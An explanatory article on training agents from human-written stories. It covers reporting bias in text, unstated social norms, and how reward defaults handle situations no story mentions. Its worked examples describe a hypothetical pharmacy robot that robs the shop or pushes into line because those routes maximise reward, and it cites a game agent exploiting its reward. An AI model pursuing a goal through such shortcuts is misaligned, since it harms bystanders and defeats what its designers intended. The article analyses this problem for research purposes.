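# Reporting bias and unstated norms when learning behaviour from stories

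## Stories as a source of reward, and what storytellers leave out

Learning from stories is a method of training an artificial agent, a program or robot that chooses its own actions. People write short accounts of someone doing an everyday task, a program converts the accounts into rewards, and the agent learns the behaviour that earns the most reward. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, introduced the method in 2016. They hoped an agent could learn how people normally do things without a programmer writing out every rule of decent behaviour.

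Storytellers skip the steps that everyone takes for granted, and they seldom mention a prohibition that no reader would think of breaking. The agent still has to take those steps, and it can still break those prohibitions.

### States, actions and rewards

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. A state is the agent's current situation. For example, a robot might be standing outside a pharmacy with a prescription and no money. An action is anything the agent can do in that state, such as going in or turning back. Each action leads to a new state, and chance sometimes affects which one. The reward function gives the agent a number, which can be negative, for each state or action. After many attempts, the agent settles on a policy, which picks an action for every state it might be in.

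What the agent learns to maximise is the long-run total of these numbers, so it will accept a small loss now for a large gain later. Designers often make later rewards count for less, and they do this with a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1. If the rewards on successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the agent maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When γ is 1, a reward keeps its full value however late it comes, but when γ is 0.9, each step of delay cuts its remaining value by a tenth, so the agent favours earlier rewards. The formula includes the designer's intentions only so far as the designer managed to turn them into numbers.

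### The robot at the pharmacy

The standard example comes from Riedl and Harrison's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016). Someone who is ill and cannot leave home sends a robot to fill a prescription. The robot earns a large reward for getting the medicine and loses a little for every action, to discourage delay. The best plan under that reward may well be to rob the pharmacy, because robbery is quicker than waiting for the pharmacist, according to a passage from the paper quoted in everwas' *How to train a robot to be nice* (2016). Georgia Tech's announcement of the work, also titled *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), mentions that the robot could also deal politely with the pharmacists or wait in line, but both take time.

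Suppose the robot gets a reward of 100 for bringing the medicine home and a penalty of 1 for each action. Robbing the shop takes 10 actions, and waiting and paying takes 30. Without discounting, robbery earns a total of 90 and paying earns 70. If the designer instead removes the penalty and sets γ to 0.9, the robot receives its 100 on the tenth action if it robs the shop and on the thirtieth if it pays. Discounted to the start, those rewards are worth about 39 and 5. Discounting alone can therefore make the robot rob the shop, even if the designer never thought of penalising time.

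Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, built a small simulated version of the errand and expected theft for the same reason: an agent rewarded only for getting the drugs will tend to steal them, since stealing takes the fewest actions. The robot in these examples is neither malicious nor malfunctioning. Riedl told The World (2016) that such robots are trying to "super-optimize". In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Riedl (2019) called such cases commonsense goal failures, in which an agent gets the wrong result because someone did not fully state the goal or how the agent should reach it. He blamed the human operator. People are used to instructing other people, who already know to pay for things in shops, and they easily forget that a machine does not share that knowledge.

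The obvious way to add what is missing from the reward is hand-specification, in which a designer writes rules, penalties or weights for particular situations. Each one covers only a situation that the designer foresaw. In the invented example, a penalty of 50 for robbery lowers the robber's total to 40, so the honest purchase scores higher. But if pushing to the front of the line and then paying takes 22 actions, it scores 78, which is more than the honest purchase, and the robot will push. The designer can add a penalty for pushing, but then has to consider that the robot might take a finished order that another customer has left on the counter.

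Riedl and Harrison argued that agents should learn human values from stories because programmers cannot easily enumerate those values in full. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) went further and called it intractable to encode a comprehensive set of values by hand for any domain as complex as the real world. Others have described similar difficulties with specifying what an agent should do. OpenAI reported that an agent outscored human players of a video game by about 20 percent through behaviour its designers had not wanted, and concluded that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want and so reward something easier to measure. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) noted that in text-based games, a reward for finishing the task can lead an agent to harm itself or others along the way. In *Story Shaping*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023) wrote that the difficulty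 arises wherever a designer cares how an agent achieves a result as well as whether it does.

### Why stories

An agent can also learn values from people by watching them demonstrate a task, or by inferring the reward that would explain their behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) lists the amount of human input these methods need as a drawback. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl add in *Learning from Stories* that a demonstrator must usually know the agent's environment, because the demonstration has to take place there, and that physical demonstrations can be hard for elderly or disabled people. By contrast, almost anyone can tell a story about an everyday task such as going to the pharmacy.

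Stories also carry values that their tellers never set out to teach. In the interview with The World, Riedl said that storytellers "cannot help but" include the values they hold and would like to see in good citizens. The pharmacy example shows how an agent might learn such values. Most accounts of buying medicine include paying for it. Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, rewards an agent for following the sequences of events that the stories share, so an agent that runs off with the medicine misses the reward for paying. As Riedl points out, nobody has to tell the agent what stealing is or why it should avoid it.

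That is an attractive result, and it depends on the tellers having mentioned the payment.

### What a five-sentence story omits

Here is a story of the kind such a system might learn from, written for illustration:

> Sam's sister was ill, so he drove to the pharmacy with her prescription. He waited in line. When his turn came, he gave the prescription to the pharmacist. He paid for the medicine. Then he drove home and gave it to his sister.

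No reader would think anything was missing from the story of Sam's errand, but a robot that had to reproduce the errand would need many details the story leaves out. The following list of them is far from complete.

| Part of the story | Ordinary actions missing | Rules of conduct missing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to the pharmacy | Find the keys, park, open the shop door | Do not block the entrance with the car |
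| Waiting in line | Find the end of the line, move up when it moves | Do not read other customers' prescriptions |
| Handing over the prescription | Walk to the counter, give the sister's name | Do not go behind the counter; do not alter the prescription |
| Paying | Take out a card, pick up the bag | Do not pick up somebody else's bag |
| Going home | Walk back to the car, carry the medicine indoors | Do not sample the medicine; do not tell the neighbours what it is for |

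The middle column holds mundane steps, which are ordinary actions that the task needs but storytellers usually skip. The right-hand column holds unstated norms, which are rules of conduct that people expect others to follow but seldom state. *Learning Norms from Stories* points out that humans also expect artificial agents to conform to social norms, even when nobody has communicated those norms to them.

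Both kinds are absent from the text, but the agent can learn only one of them by trial and error. It has to cross the floor before it can hand anything to the pharmacist, so if it earns a reward for handing over the prescription, it will eventually learn to walk to the counter. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) relies on this. It gives a similar example, in which going inside a store may require the agent to find its way there first, and reinforcement learning lets it work out those actions for itself. The same reward doesn't teach the robot not to read the prescription of the woman next in line, because Sam's sister gets her medicine either way.

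The story does convey some norms, since Sam waits and pays. These are things Sam does, so a teller can report them, and a robot that skips them departs from the story. Sam also respected strangers' privacy throughout his visit, but this meant not doing something, so there was no event for a teller to report. A robot could therefore follow all five sentences and still read every prescription in the shop.

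Some of what a story leaves out is both a step and a norm. Waiting while the pharmacist fills the order, for example, is part of the errand and also good manners, so a robot that reaches over the counter to speed things up gets both wrong. The two kinds of omission still need different remedies. An agent needs a way to discover what works to fill in a missing step, but it can learn a missing norm only from information about what people mind, because knowing what works doesn't reveal that.

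### Why a competent teller omits both

More careful writing may not be enough to fix these omissions. The philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity holds that speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. For example, a listener who has been to a shop does not need to be told about the walk to the counter. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the maxim to explain why, in written text generally, people are less likely to make something the point of a sentence the more they expect it. A writer would rarely state, for instance, that someone who paid for a book then owned it.

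The maxim has a stronger effect on prohibitions. Suppose the story had a sixth sentence saying that Sam did not read the other customers' prescriptions. Readers assume that a teller has a reason for including something, so they would start to wonder whether Sam usually does read them. Gordon and Van Durme also note that an explicit statement often implies that what it reports is not usually the case. Mentioning a tree with no branches, for example, suggests that trees generally have them. A teller who added the norms would therefore mislead human readers, and better tellers are less likely to include them.

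Gordon and Van Durme use the term reporting bias for the mismatch between how often things happen or hold and how often people write about them. In the web text they examined, "murdered" appeared about four times as often as "breathed". They attribute the bias partly to the maxim of quantity and partly to people's desire to be interesting. Riedl had this desire in mind when he observed that a news story about a bank robbery reports what set that robbery apart from others. A program that reads such stories may never learn what all bank robberies have in common.

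Two things reduce the problem. People do write about norms when somebody breaks one, and Riedl notes that a story about an unexpected event lets a reader infer what would normally have happened. An account of a customer who was thrown out for reading over people's shoulders would teach the rule against it, but only to a reader who recognised the customer as a bad example. A system that rewards an agent for re-enacting stories would need to recognise this too. Researchers can also choose their stories. Riedl suggests paying people online to write typical accounts of a situation at whatever level of detail the researcher wants, and he points to children's books that explain what happens at the doctor's. This should help more with the steps than with the norms, because a writer can list every step of an errand but not everything that Sam did not do.

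### Situations that no story mentions

Even a teller who ignored Grice could not write down everything the agent needs, because the teller does not know what the agent can do. Before a story can yield any reward, someone or something has to match its events to the states and actions in the agent's environment, which is called grounding. Harrison and colleagues warn that grounding can fail because a story may contain events for which the agent has no action (Sam drives, but the robot may have no car), or because the agent may need actions that appear in no story. For example, a robot with a long arm can reach the shelves behind a pharmacy counter from where the customers stand, a possibility that few people who write about pharmacies consider.

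*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) raises a related objection, that stories may not be detailed enough to describe sophisticated behaviour such as driving a car. The paper makes this point in a remark on earlier work and does not test it, but the objection is plausible. "He drove to the pharmacy" leaves out thousands of small corrections to the wheel and many decisions about other people's safety.

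An unmentioned situation is a state or action that the agent can reach but that no training story names. Some situations go unmentioned because of reporting bias, and others because the storytellers did not know enough about the environment. What does the agent do in such a situation? If the stories give it no guidance, can it learn what to do from another source, without a designer going back to specifying behaviour by hand?

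The oldest candidate is the commonsense knowledge base, a collection of everyday facts, expectations or social rules stored in a form that programs can query. Cyc and ConceptNet are two well-known examples. Riedl proposed commonsense knowledge as a remedy for goal failures like the pharmacy robbery, but judged in 2019 that the existing collections were incomplete and that little was readily available on how people expect one another to behave during a task. Researchers built some of these collections by asking people to write down obvious facts, and others by using programs to extract facts from ordinary text. The second kind could have the same gaps as the stories, because people also leave obvious facts out of ordinary text.

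## Counts of what written text mentions and omits

Writers mention heads far more often than gallbladders, though almost everyone has both. In about a trillion words of web text, Gordon and Van Durme found 18,907,427 mentions of somebody's head, in phrases such as "my head" or "her head", and 17,419 mentions of somebody's gallbladder. A program that used these counts to estimate how common body parts are would calculate that about one person in a thousand has a gallbladder.

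Existing lists of body parts are enough to correct that mistake without the web. Gordon and Van Durme worried more about subtler knowledge that no one would think to list. If text misrepresents something as simple as anatomy, it probably does worse on the small expectations involved in an errand.

### Murders, hugs and punctuality

They took their counts from Google's Web 1T collection, which lists short sequences of words and how often each occurred on the web around 2006, and from the output of Knext. Knext is a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence and removes the particulars, so that a sentence about a woman hugging her brother becomes "a person may hug a person". By then it had produced 73 million distinct statements of this kind from newspapers, novels, Wikipedia, blogs and other text. The table gives both counts for ten events, some everyday and some less so.

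| Event | Knext | Web 1T |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke | 372,042 | 11,577,917 |
| Laughed | 179,395 | 3,904,519 |
| Breathed | 41,215 | 725,034 |
| Was late | 31,168 | 368,922 |
| Blinked | 21,973 | 390,692 |
| Murdered | 16,890 | 2,843,529 |
| Hugged | 11,453 | 610,040 |
| Inhaled | 5,617 | 984,613 |
| Exhaled | 4,052 | 168,985 |
| Was on time | 14 | 23,997 |

For some of these pairs, we can tell without statistics that the word counts don't match how often the events happen. Anyone who inhales has to exhale, yet "inhaled" is nearly six times as frequent as "exhaled" on the web, perhaps because people also inhale smoke and other things worth mentioning.

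The proportions in the Knext column differ from those in the web column. Mentions of murder outnumber mentions of hugging by nearly five to one on the web but only by about three to two in Knext, where breathing is mentioned more often than murder. The ratio of being late to being on time, however, grows from about 15 to 1 on the web to more than 2,000 to 1 in Knext. Gordon and Van Durme attribute part of the difference to filtering. For example, Knext discards a statement about murder unless it includes a victim. Facts extracted from text can therefore reflect both the writers' bias and distortion added by the extraction program.

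Nobody knows the true frequency of most events in the table. Traffic is an exception, because governments count crashes. Gordon and Van Durme compared American figures for 2006 with mentions on the web.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of crashes or accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 |
| Airplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 |

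Per mile travelled, a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash as a plane, but the web contained more than twice as many mentions of plane crashes as of motorcycle crashes. The mentions weren't limited to one country or one year, so dividing them by the 83 American plane crashes would be meaningless. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone could work out the relative danger of the two vehicles from the counts of mentions.

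### What makes something worth writing down

Gordon and Van Durme offer five hypotheses to explain such counts. They illustrate them with examples and do not test them separately.

Following Grice's maxim of quantity, writers tend to leave out facts that readers already expect. A writer might mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. Someone who writes "I crashed my car" may add that it was totalled, since crashes vary in severity, but a report of a suicide bombing would rarely add that the bomber died.

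People report surprising things, but they also report unsurprising things that they value. An account of a forest fire will include the houses and people lost, but probably not the chipmunks. An unusual fact can still be too trivial to mention, such as a scratch on someone's left bicep. What people mention also varies by genre, since a sports page and a celebrity magazine leave out different parts of the same day.

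The last hypothesis poses the biggest problem for learning common sense from text. Some knowledge may never be written down, because people either have it before they can talk or learn it by moving around in the world. People rarely write that a person can't grab something out of reach or walk through a wall, though an agent can learn about walls by bumping into them.

### When breaches look like normal conduct

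Being late breaks the norm of being on time. A program that treated the web counts for the two phrases as real frequencies would estimate that people are on time about 6 percent of the time. Some of the late cases may refer to the hour, as in "it was late, so we went home". But Knext's statements are about people being late, and punctuality is even rarer among them. An agent that learned from these counts to behave as people usually do would therefore usually arrive late.

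The comparison of murders with hugs differs from the punctuality example because hugging people isn't how anyone obeys the norm against murder. People obey it by not murdering anyone, which, like Sam's respect for other customers' privacy, leaves no event to report. Punctuality is unusual in having a phrase of its own that a program can count, whereas for most prohibitions a program can count only the breaches.

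So a learner that relies on how often text mentions a behaviour may underestimate how often people behave well, or even have no examples of good behaviour to estimate from, despite having a fair number of bad behaviour.

Gordon and Van Durme's other figures suggest that a programmer could not correct the counts by inverting them and treating whatever people write about most as the exception. "Won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. People wrote "won the academy award" more than three times as often as "nominated for the academy award". Writers therefore over-report success as well as wrongdoing. But speaking and laughing, the first entries in the table, really are common, so inverting the counts would wrongly make them exceptions.

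Frequency is still of some use. Knext extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times, and the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth 126 times. When people judged 480 of Knext's statements, they gave better ratings to those the program had found at least twice than to those it had found once, but further repetitions made little difference. A high count shows that a statement is probably not a one-off error, but it is weak evidence of how things normally go.

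### Counts from 2025 and 2026

*Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Our World in Data, 2025) compares text with reality on a subject with good official records. It uses 2023 death statistics for the United States and that year's coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Among the 15 causes of death studied, heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 percent of deaths and 7 percent of coverage, while homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of articles was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the country that year, the ratio was over 18,000.

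The very large number for terrorism calls for some caution. Acisu (2025), in a methods note also called *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, explains that the search included articles about terrorism in conflicts, while the death figures cover only American deaths. The search terms for homicide included "assault" and "violent crime", which often involve no deaths. However, the count excluded articles that mentioned a cause only once, and repeating the search across more than 200 American news sources gave similar results.

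The same pattern holds over an earlier and longer period. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, the researcher Isch searched 823,406 articles published from 1999 to 2020 and found one article for every 323 heart disease deaths and 36 articles for every terrorism death.

Heart disease breaks no rule, so these figures could reflect a preference for sudden events rather than for wrongdoing. Accidents partly test this because they are also sudden. They made up 7.8 percent of the deaths and 9.7 percent of the *New York Times* coverage, which is close to proportional. A death may therefore attract far more writing when somebody is to blame. The comparison is rough, though, because many accidental deaths happen quietly at home.

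Captions should be a fairer test than news, because news is supposed to be about exceptions, while a caption describes whatever is in the picture, however dull. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched several large collections of image captions for words that express position, number, time or negation. They read 100 matches of each kind in each collection to estimate how many described such a thing in the image. In LAION, a collection of about two billion images with text from the web, they estimated that 0.1 percent of captions described where one thing was in relation to another and 0.1 percent mentioned what was absent, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 percent.

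Negation is especially relevant to norms because a prohibition is easiest to express as something people don't do. Kamath and colleagues also looked at COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs with captions written by paid workers. These workers mentioned numbers in about 10 percent of captions, far more than in LAION, but negation stayed at about 0.1 percent. Paying people to describe ordinary scenes may add visible detail without adding many mentions of what is absent.

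When Kamath and colleagues gave annotators instructions that asked for negations and descriptions of time, the annotators produced them. But someone first had to realise that negations were missing. One general request for them is enough for captions, whereas nobody could list everything that Sam didn't do on his errand.

### Getting at what writers take for granted

Writers often assume things they don't state. Gordon and Van Durme therefore suggest that programs should rely less on what writers assert and more on what they assume.

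The sentence "I forgot the money to buy groceries" reports a lapse of memory, but it makes sense only under the presupposition that people use money to buy groceries. A program can pick out the phrase about the money, replace the particulars with general terms, and produce "a person may use money to buy things". This would be useful to the robot at the pharmacy, but it establishes only that paying is possible. It doesn't rule out leaving without paying, which is also possible and takes less time.

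Forbes and Choi (2017), in *Verb Physics*, used a similar idea to recover physical facts. For example, if Tyler entered his house, the house must be bigger than Tyler. Their program combined many such clues to compare things by size, weight, strength, rigidness and speed. In one set of tests it chose the right answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for always choosing the most common answer. It needed some human judgements to start from, and with fewer of them it scored 65 percent, about the same as a simpler classifier. The sizes of houses and people also limit how anyone can talk about them, but it's less clear that the privacy of prescriptions affects people's choice of verbs as regularly.

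A second clue is a disconfirmed expectation, where a writer reports that the usual thing didn't happen. *Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences* (Gordon and Schubert, 2011) describes a program that looks for words such as "but" and "yet". In one of its example sentences, a ship weighed anchor and ran out its big guns, but did not fire a shot. The "but" implies that a reader would expect the ship to fire. The program removes the "not", generalises from this ship to any ship, and produces the rule that if a ship weighs anchor and runs out its big guns, it may fire a shot.

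They tested the method on personal stories from blogs, which are closer to an agent's training stories than newspapers are. Two judges rated 100 of the rules on a scale from 1, for a clear and plausible rule, to 5. Their average ratings were 1.84 and 2.45, so the rules were mostly decent, although the judges agreed only moderately. A later paper by Gordon and Schubert, *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, applied the same reasoning to time. "Bob hasn't slept in two days" suggests that people normally sleep more often than that, while hardly anyone would write that Bob hadn't slept in two hours. Their program combined such sentences with others that give a frequency or a last occurrence to estimate how often people do things. On the same kind of scale, two judges gave its estimates average ratings of about 2.5, compared with 3.1 and 3.5 for a baseline that always answered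 "daily".

This method gets around part of reporting bias by recovering ordinary facts from reports of exceptions. But an agent shouldn't always act on the expectations it recovers. From "She was poor but proud", the 2011 program derived the rule that if a female is poor, then she may not be proud. The program correctly identified what the writer expected readers to assume, but that assumption was a prejudice.

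The statement that the tree had no branches was an implicit denial, a statement suggesting that the usual case is different. Some implicit denials are less informative. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests only that pencils aren't always blue, not what colour they usually are. Inferring what is normal is even riskier with conduct. A customer who writes that the pharmacist was polite may mention it because pharmacists are usually rude, or because customers value politeness even when they expect it. Gordon and Van Durme's hypotheses allow for both explanations, and a program that always chose the first would learn that rudeness is normal.

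Apologies are more promising, at least for norms. Here is an invented example:

> "Sorry, I didn't see the line," the man said, and he went to the back of it.

The apology implies that the man did something he believes others mind. His excuse shows that this was going ahead of people who were waiting, and what he does next shows how he should have behaved. A rebuke from the pharmacist would reveal the same norm. The words "but" and "yet" don't give this information, because they mark what people expect to happen, and people can expect something without minding if it doesn't happen.

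A program that learned norms from apologies would have to find the part of the sentence that says what the apology is for. Gordon and Schubert's example, "Joe apologized repeatedly, hoping to be forgiven", suggests why people apologise but doesn't say what Joe did. People also say sorry for asking a question or sneezing, so not every apology is a sign of a broken norm. An apology can reveal a norm only after somebody has broken it and somebody else has found that worth writing about, so the norms that almost nobody breaks would still be the hardest to find.

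All these methods produce candidates that may be wrong, and counting how often each candidate appears brings the original bias back. Zhang, Rudinger and colleagues (2016), in *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*, therefore used text only to generate possibilities, which people then rated on a five-point scale from very likely to impossible. For instance, if Sam bought a new clock, it is very likely that the clock runs. One reason to ask people for ratings is that they readily confirm obvious facts they would never volunteer, such as that a dog is larger than a pencil. The same might be true of norms, so that someone who would never think to write "do not sample the medicine" would readily agree with it. Rating candidate rules is less work than writing them from scratch, but a person still has to judge each one.

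### Books for people who don't know yet

If writers omit what readers already know, books for readers who know very little should omit less. Romero and Razniewski (2022), in *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?*, tested this with InfantBooks, a set of 496 picture-book-length texts for children aged one to six. They compared these with 108 older children's books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, C4, a large general collection of web pages, and the 11 percent of C4 that scored as easy to read on a formula based on word and sentence length.

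They used 4,245 properties of 638 things as a list of obvious facts, such as that an alligator is long and that it is green, and counted how often each collection stated one of these facts. Several people had volunteered each property in an earlier study.

| Collection | Obvious facts per 1,000 sentences | Obvious facts per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 10.0 | 4.9 |
| Older children's books | 10.3 | 4.9 |
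| Easy pages from C4 | 11.0 | 7.7 |
| InfantBooks | 30.7 | 25.6 |

Books for the youngest children state obvious facts about three times as often per sentence as ordinary web text, and about five times as often per word. Books for older children barely differ from web text, so the effect seems to disappear by the reading level of *Alice*. Romero and Razniewski also found that obvious facts became more frequent across C4 as pages became easier to read. Simple writing may therefore explain some of the result, regardless of who the readers are.

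They then trained the language model BERT a little further on each collection and tested it on filling in blanks in sentences about everyday things. The score depended on how highly the model ranked the right word: 1 for first place, one half for second, and so on. With InfantBooks, the average score rose from 0.149 to 0.174 on the list of obvious properties and from 0.433 to 0.471 on a set of human-written sentences, but fell from 0.270 to 0.260 on sentences linked to ConceptNet. In a second kind of test, where they had also trained a model directly on ConceptNet, the books made very little difference. Romero and Razniewski call the gains modest, which seems fair. Still, two megabytes of picture books had some effect on a model trained on so much more text, which is a point in favour of choosing the text carefully.

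However, children's books don't always depict the world accurately. After the model was trained on InfantBooks, its completions of a sentence about what bears do included singing, dancing and kissing, as well as eating, walking and sleeping.

All the tests concern properties of things and facts about the world, which is a bigger limitation for an agent that has to behave well in a shop. Romero and Razniewski didn't count statements about how to behave. Parents explain manners to small children, and picture books probably do too, but this study doesn't show how many norms the books contain or whether the obvious prohibitions are among them.

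### What a count can't settle

Gordon and Van Durme say that measuring the full extent of reporting bias would require true frequencies for all sorts of events, which mostly don't exist. Governments record crashes and deaths, but nobody records how often customers wait their turn or avoid looking at each other's prescriptions. For norms, the evidence shows the direction of the bias in a few cases but not its size.

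A count of zero is particularly hard to interpret. If no page in a collection mentions customers climbing over the pharmacy counter, that could be because it never happens, because it happens and nobody cares, or because everybody knows it's wrong. The text looks the same in all three cases, but an agent would need to treat them very differently.

The collections also differ from the stories that train agents. Web pages, newspapers and captions have readers who want to know something new. Riedl's storytellers would be paid by a researcher to write typical accounts of an errand, and they might mention waiting in line because they were asked for an ordinary trip to the pharmacy. Gordon and Van Durme's point about genre applies here, so the ratio of lateness to punctuality on the web in 2006 can't be carried over to such stories. The captions in COCO give some reason to expect that paid writers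 will include more visible details and still leave out what didn't happen. But captions aren't errand stories, and someone would have to count the omissions in a set of errand stories to find out what it leaves out.

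## What a reward built from stories implies for situations no story mentions

When instructions leave something out, a sensible person uses their own judgement. A reward function can't leave anything out, because it gives a number for every state, or for every combination of a state and an action. If no story mentions reaching over a pharmacy counter, the agent still receives some number when it reaches over, and that number affects what it learns.

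A reward built from stories often assigns zero value to anything the stories don't mention. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduces a set of small test environments, describes a robot that has to move a box. An objective that covers only the box may amount to indifference about a vase in the robot's path, even though nobody decided that the vase was worthless. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) predicts that a robot with such an objective will probably knock the vase over.

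If nobody chooses a default for what the stories omit, the software will supply one. The simplest defaults are zero reward and a uniform penalty for every unmentioned action. An agent can also treat its reward as uncertain evidence of what the designer wanted, or infer what people want from how they have already arranged their surroundings. These four defaults lead to different behaviour in a pharmacy with a few customers waiting.

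### Three customers ahead

In Sam's story, he waited in line and then gave the prescription to the pharmacist. Suppose the robot is in line behind three customers and already has its reward for waiting, because a program matched the sentence about waiting to the first moment the robot stood there. The next plot event (a cluster of sentences in which different tellers describe the same action) is handing over the prescription.

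Handing over the prescription gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, which is one attempt at the task. Every other action gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Harrison and colleagues used these values in Quixote because they gave acceptable results. The robot can wait three turns, or it can push past everyone in one action.

Pushing: −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8

Waiting: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 2 ≈ −1.25

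So the robot pushes. Suppose a designer, or some other source, tells it that pushing in is wrong. A reward can represent this only as an extra penalty. A penalty of 1 doubles what the robot loses by pushing and lowers the value of pushing to −0.2, but the robot still pushes. Waiting becomes the better choice only if the penalty is above about 2.05.

Knowing that pushing in is wrong is therefore not enough. The robot also needs to know how wrong it is, measured against the reward for the task and the cost of time. A commonsense knowledge base that merely listed pushing in as rude wouldn't supply that weight. Nor is 2.05 a fact about pushing in. It rises to about 2.39 if the designer pays 4 for the handover instead of 2, and it also depends on how long the line is:

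| Turns to wait | Value of waiting | Penalty needed to stop the robot pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.28 | 1.08 |
| 3 | −1.25 | 2.05 |
| 5 | −2.91 | 3.71 |
| 10 | −5.82 | 6.62 |

A penalty of 10.8 would be enough for a line of any length, because the discounted penalty for waiting never exceeds 10. A designer who used that figure could stop worrying about lines, but would need a similar calculation for interrupting the pharmacist, standing too close to people and everything else in the right-hand column of the table about Sam's errand.

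### Zero and a uniform penalty

The robot still pushes even if the designer removes the cost of 1 and gives every unmentioned action a reward of zero. Pushing is then worth 1.8 and waiting about 1.46, only because γ makes later rewards worth less. The penalty needed to stop the robot drops to about 0.34, but someone still has to supply it.

Raising the uniform penalty increases the advantage of pushing over waiting, even if the designer hoped it would make the robot stick to what the stories describe. The penalty applies to every action, and waiting takes more actions than pushing. With a penalty of 3 per action, pushing is worth −1.2 and waiting about −6.67, so the advantage of pushing grows from 2.05 to 5.47.

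No uniform reward for unmentioned actions works in this example. If the reward is below 0.2, the robot still pushes. If it is above 0.2, the robot does best by never handing over the prescription, because 0.2 per turn forever, after discounting, adds up to 2, the same as the reward for the handover. At exactly 0.2, the options are equally good. A uniform default gives pushing and waiting the same reward, so the robot's choice between them depends only on how long they take.

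A more selective penalty would apply to the effects of an action. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers penalising any change to the environment, but warns that the agent would also resist changes caused by nature or other people. A robot with this penalty might try to stop a customer from buying the last bottle of cough syrup.

Later proposals use narrower penalties. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarises two of them. Relative reachability penalises an agent for losing easy access to a range of states, and attainable utility preservation penalises it for changing how well it could pursue other, randomly generated goals. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) bases its penalty on the rewards the agent could still earn from later tasks, so the agent is penalised for breaking a vase if a later task might involve it. A program computes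 this penalty, so it doesn't depend on what a designer foresaw.

These penalties are better at discouraging a robot from breaking a vase than from pushing into a line of customers. A minute after the robot pushes in, the shop looks as it did before, and the robot can still do everything it could do earlier. The penalty for pushing in would probably be close to zero, unless somebody throws the robot out.

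### Treating the reward as evidence

If situations that no story mentions get zero reward or a uniform penalty, the agent treats its reward as a complete description of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent instead treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and take into account the environment the designer had in mind.

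In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly, and she prefers it to cross dirt rather than grass. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might come across lava. The program begins with Alice's reward and works out how a robot that followed it would behave in the training environment. It records the features of that behaviour, such as the number of squares of dirt and grass the robot crosses. Then it considers many candidates for what Alice might really want. Each candidate is a list of weights, w, one for each feature. The probability of a candidate, given the reward that Alice wrote, is

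P(w | Alice's reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here φ is the average feature counts of the robot's behaviour in training, and w·φ is the score the candidate gives this behaviour. The number β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The prior P(w) is how plausible the candidate was before anyone looked at Alice's reward. Z(w) adds up the corresponding scores for all the other rewards Alice could have written, so a candidate can't become more probable just by giving everything a high score.

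There was no lava in training, so φ contains no lava, and a candidate's weight on lava makes no difference to the result. A candidate that strongly penalises lava is as probable as one that ignores it, if they started out equally plausible. The robot therefore ends up uncertain about lava, which Alice forgot.

An agent that maximises its expected reward uses the average of the candidates' weights, so uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a sample of candidates and had the robot choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. A path through lava scores badly if even one of those candidates strongly penalises lava.

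They tested this on grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of the squares on the test maps were lava. A robot that used the method entered the lava less often than one that took Alice's reward literally. This was true even when the robot received only 50 numbers describing each square, with no label for lava. All the methods did worse when a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets first labelled each square, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target.

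The worst-case rule also needs a reference point. If a designer encodes one action with zeros for all its features, that action scores zero under every candidate, and the robot will choose it unless another action scores above zero under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the zero in such encodings is usually arbitrary. Setting the value of the starting state to zero makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is unsure. In their tests, comparing each path with typical behaviour in training worked best, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

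The paper compares the method to how listeners interpret speech, and cites Grice. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red assumes that not all are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". The comparison suits stories well. The tellers were thinking of an ordinary human errand, so their silence about a robot with a long arm is no more informative than Alice's silence about lava.

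The method can make the robot at the pharmacy wait only if the designer chooses a suitable prior. Suppose the candidates' extra weights on pushing range from −3 to 3. In the worst case, pushing is worth 0.8 − 3 = −2.2, which is less than waiting, so the robot waits. If the weights range only from −2 to 2, the worst case is −1.2, and the robot pushes. The stories don't determine this range, since no story includes anyone pushing in. If the tellers also skipped the waiting, each turn in line is just as uncertain as pushing, and the robot again prefers whichever takes fewer actions.

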